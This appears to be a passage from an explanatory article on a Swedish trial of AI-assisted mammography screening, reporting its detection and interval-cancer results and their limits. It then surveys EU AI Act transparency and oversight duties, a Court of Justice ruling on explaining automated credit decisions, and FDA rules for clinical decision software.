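| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the detection results in 2025. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. About 1.5% and 1.4% of women in the two groups had a false alarm.

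A higher detection rate isn't necessarily good for patients, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. The earlier screening missed many of these cancers, and they tend to be more dangerous. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The margin of error ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. It does rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was the standard set in advance.

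London's argument depends on evidence of this kind. The result includes any harm from radiologists trusting the system too much or too little, which a test of the network alone would not measure.

The trial tested only one system in one country's screening programme. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the network could safely replace radiologists. It also hasn't shown that fewer women died of breast cancer, which would take much longer to establish. A hospital with different machines or patients would need to check that the system works there, and repeat the check when the software changes.

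### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, credit and employment. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state how accurate it is and describe circumstances that could make it unsafe. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override or stop the system and who stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments suggest that awareness alone will not always prevent over-reliance.

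Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic software isn't listed, so a patient usually can't rely on Article 86 to have a scan result explained.

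The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

European data protection law already gives people some rights to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their personal data to reach the result. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but a complex formula would not be. A company that claims the information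 is a trade secret must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Such an explanation can help someone correct a wrong address or an outdated debt. It doesn't show that the prediction was accurate, or that changing the data would make the person more likely to repay.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers some software that advises health professionals, but only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on those recommendations. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, even if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

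An opaque model can therefore reach American hospitals, but it usually has to go through FDA review first. Developers often pass this review by showing that their software is as safe and effective as a device already on the market, so FDA clearance doesn't mean anyone has tested the software in a trial like MASAI.
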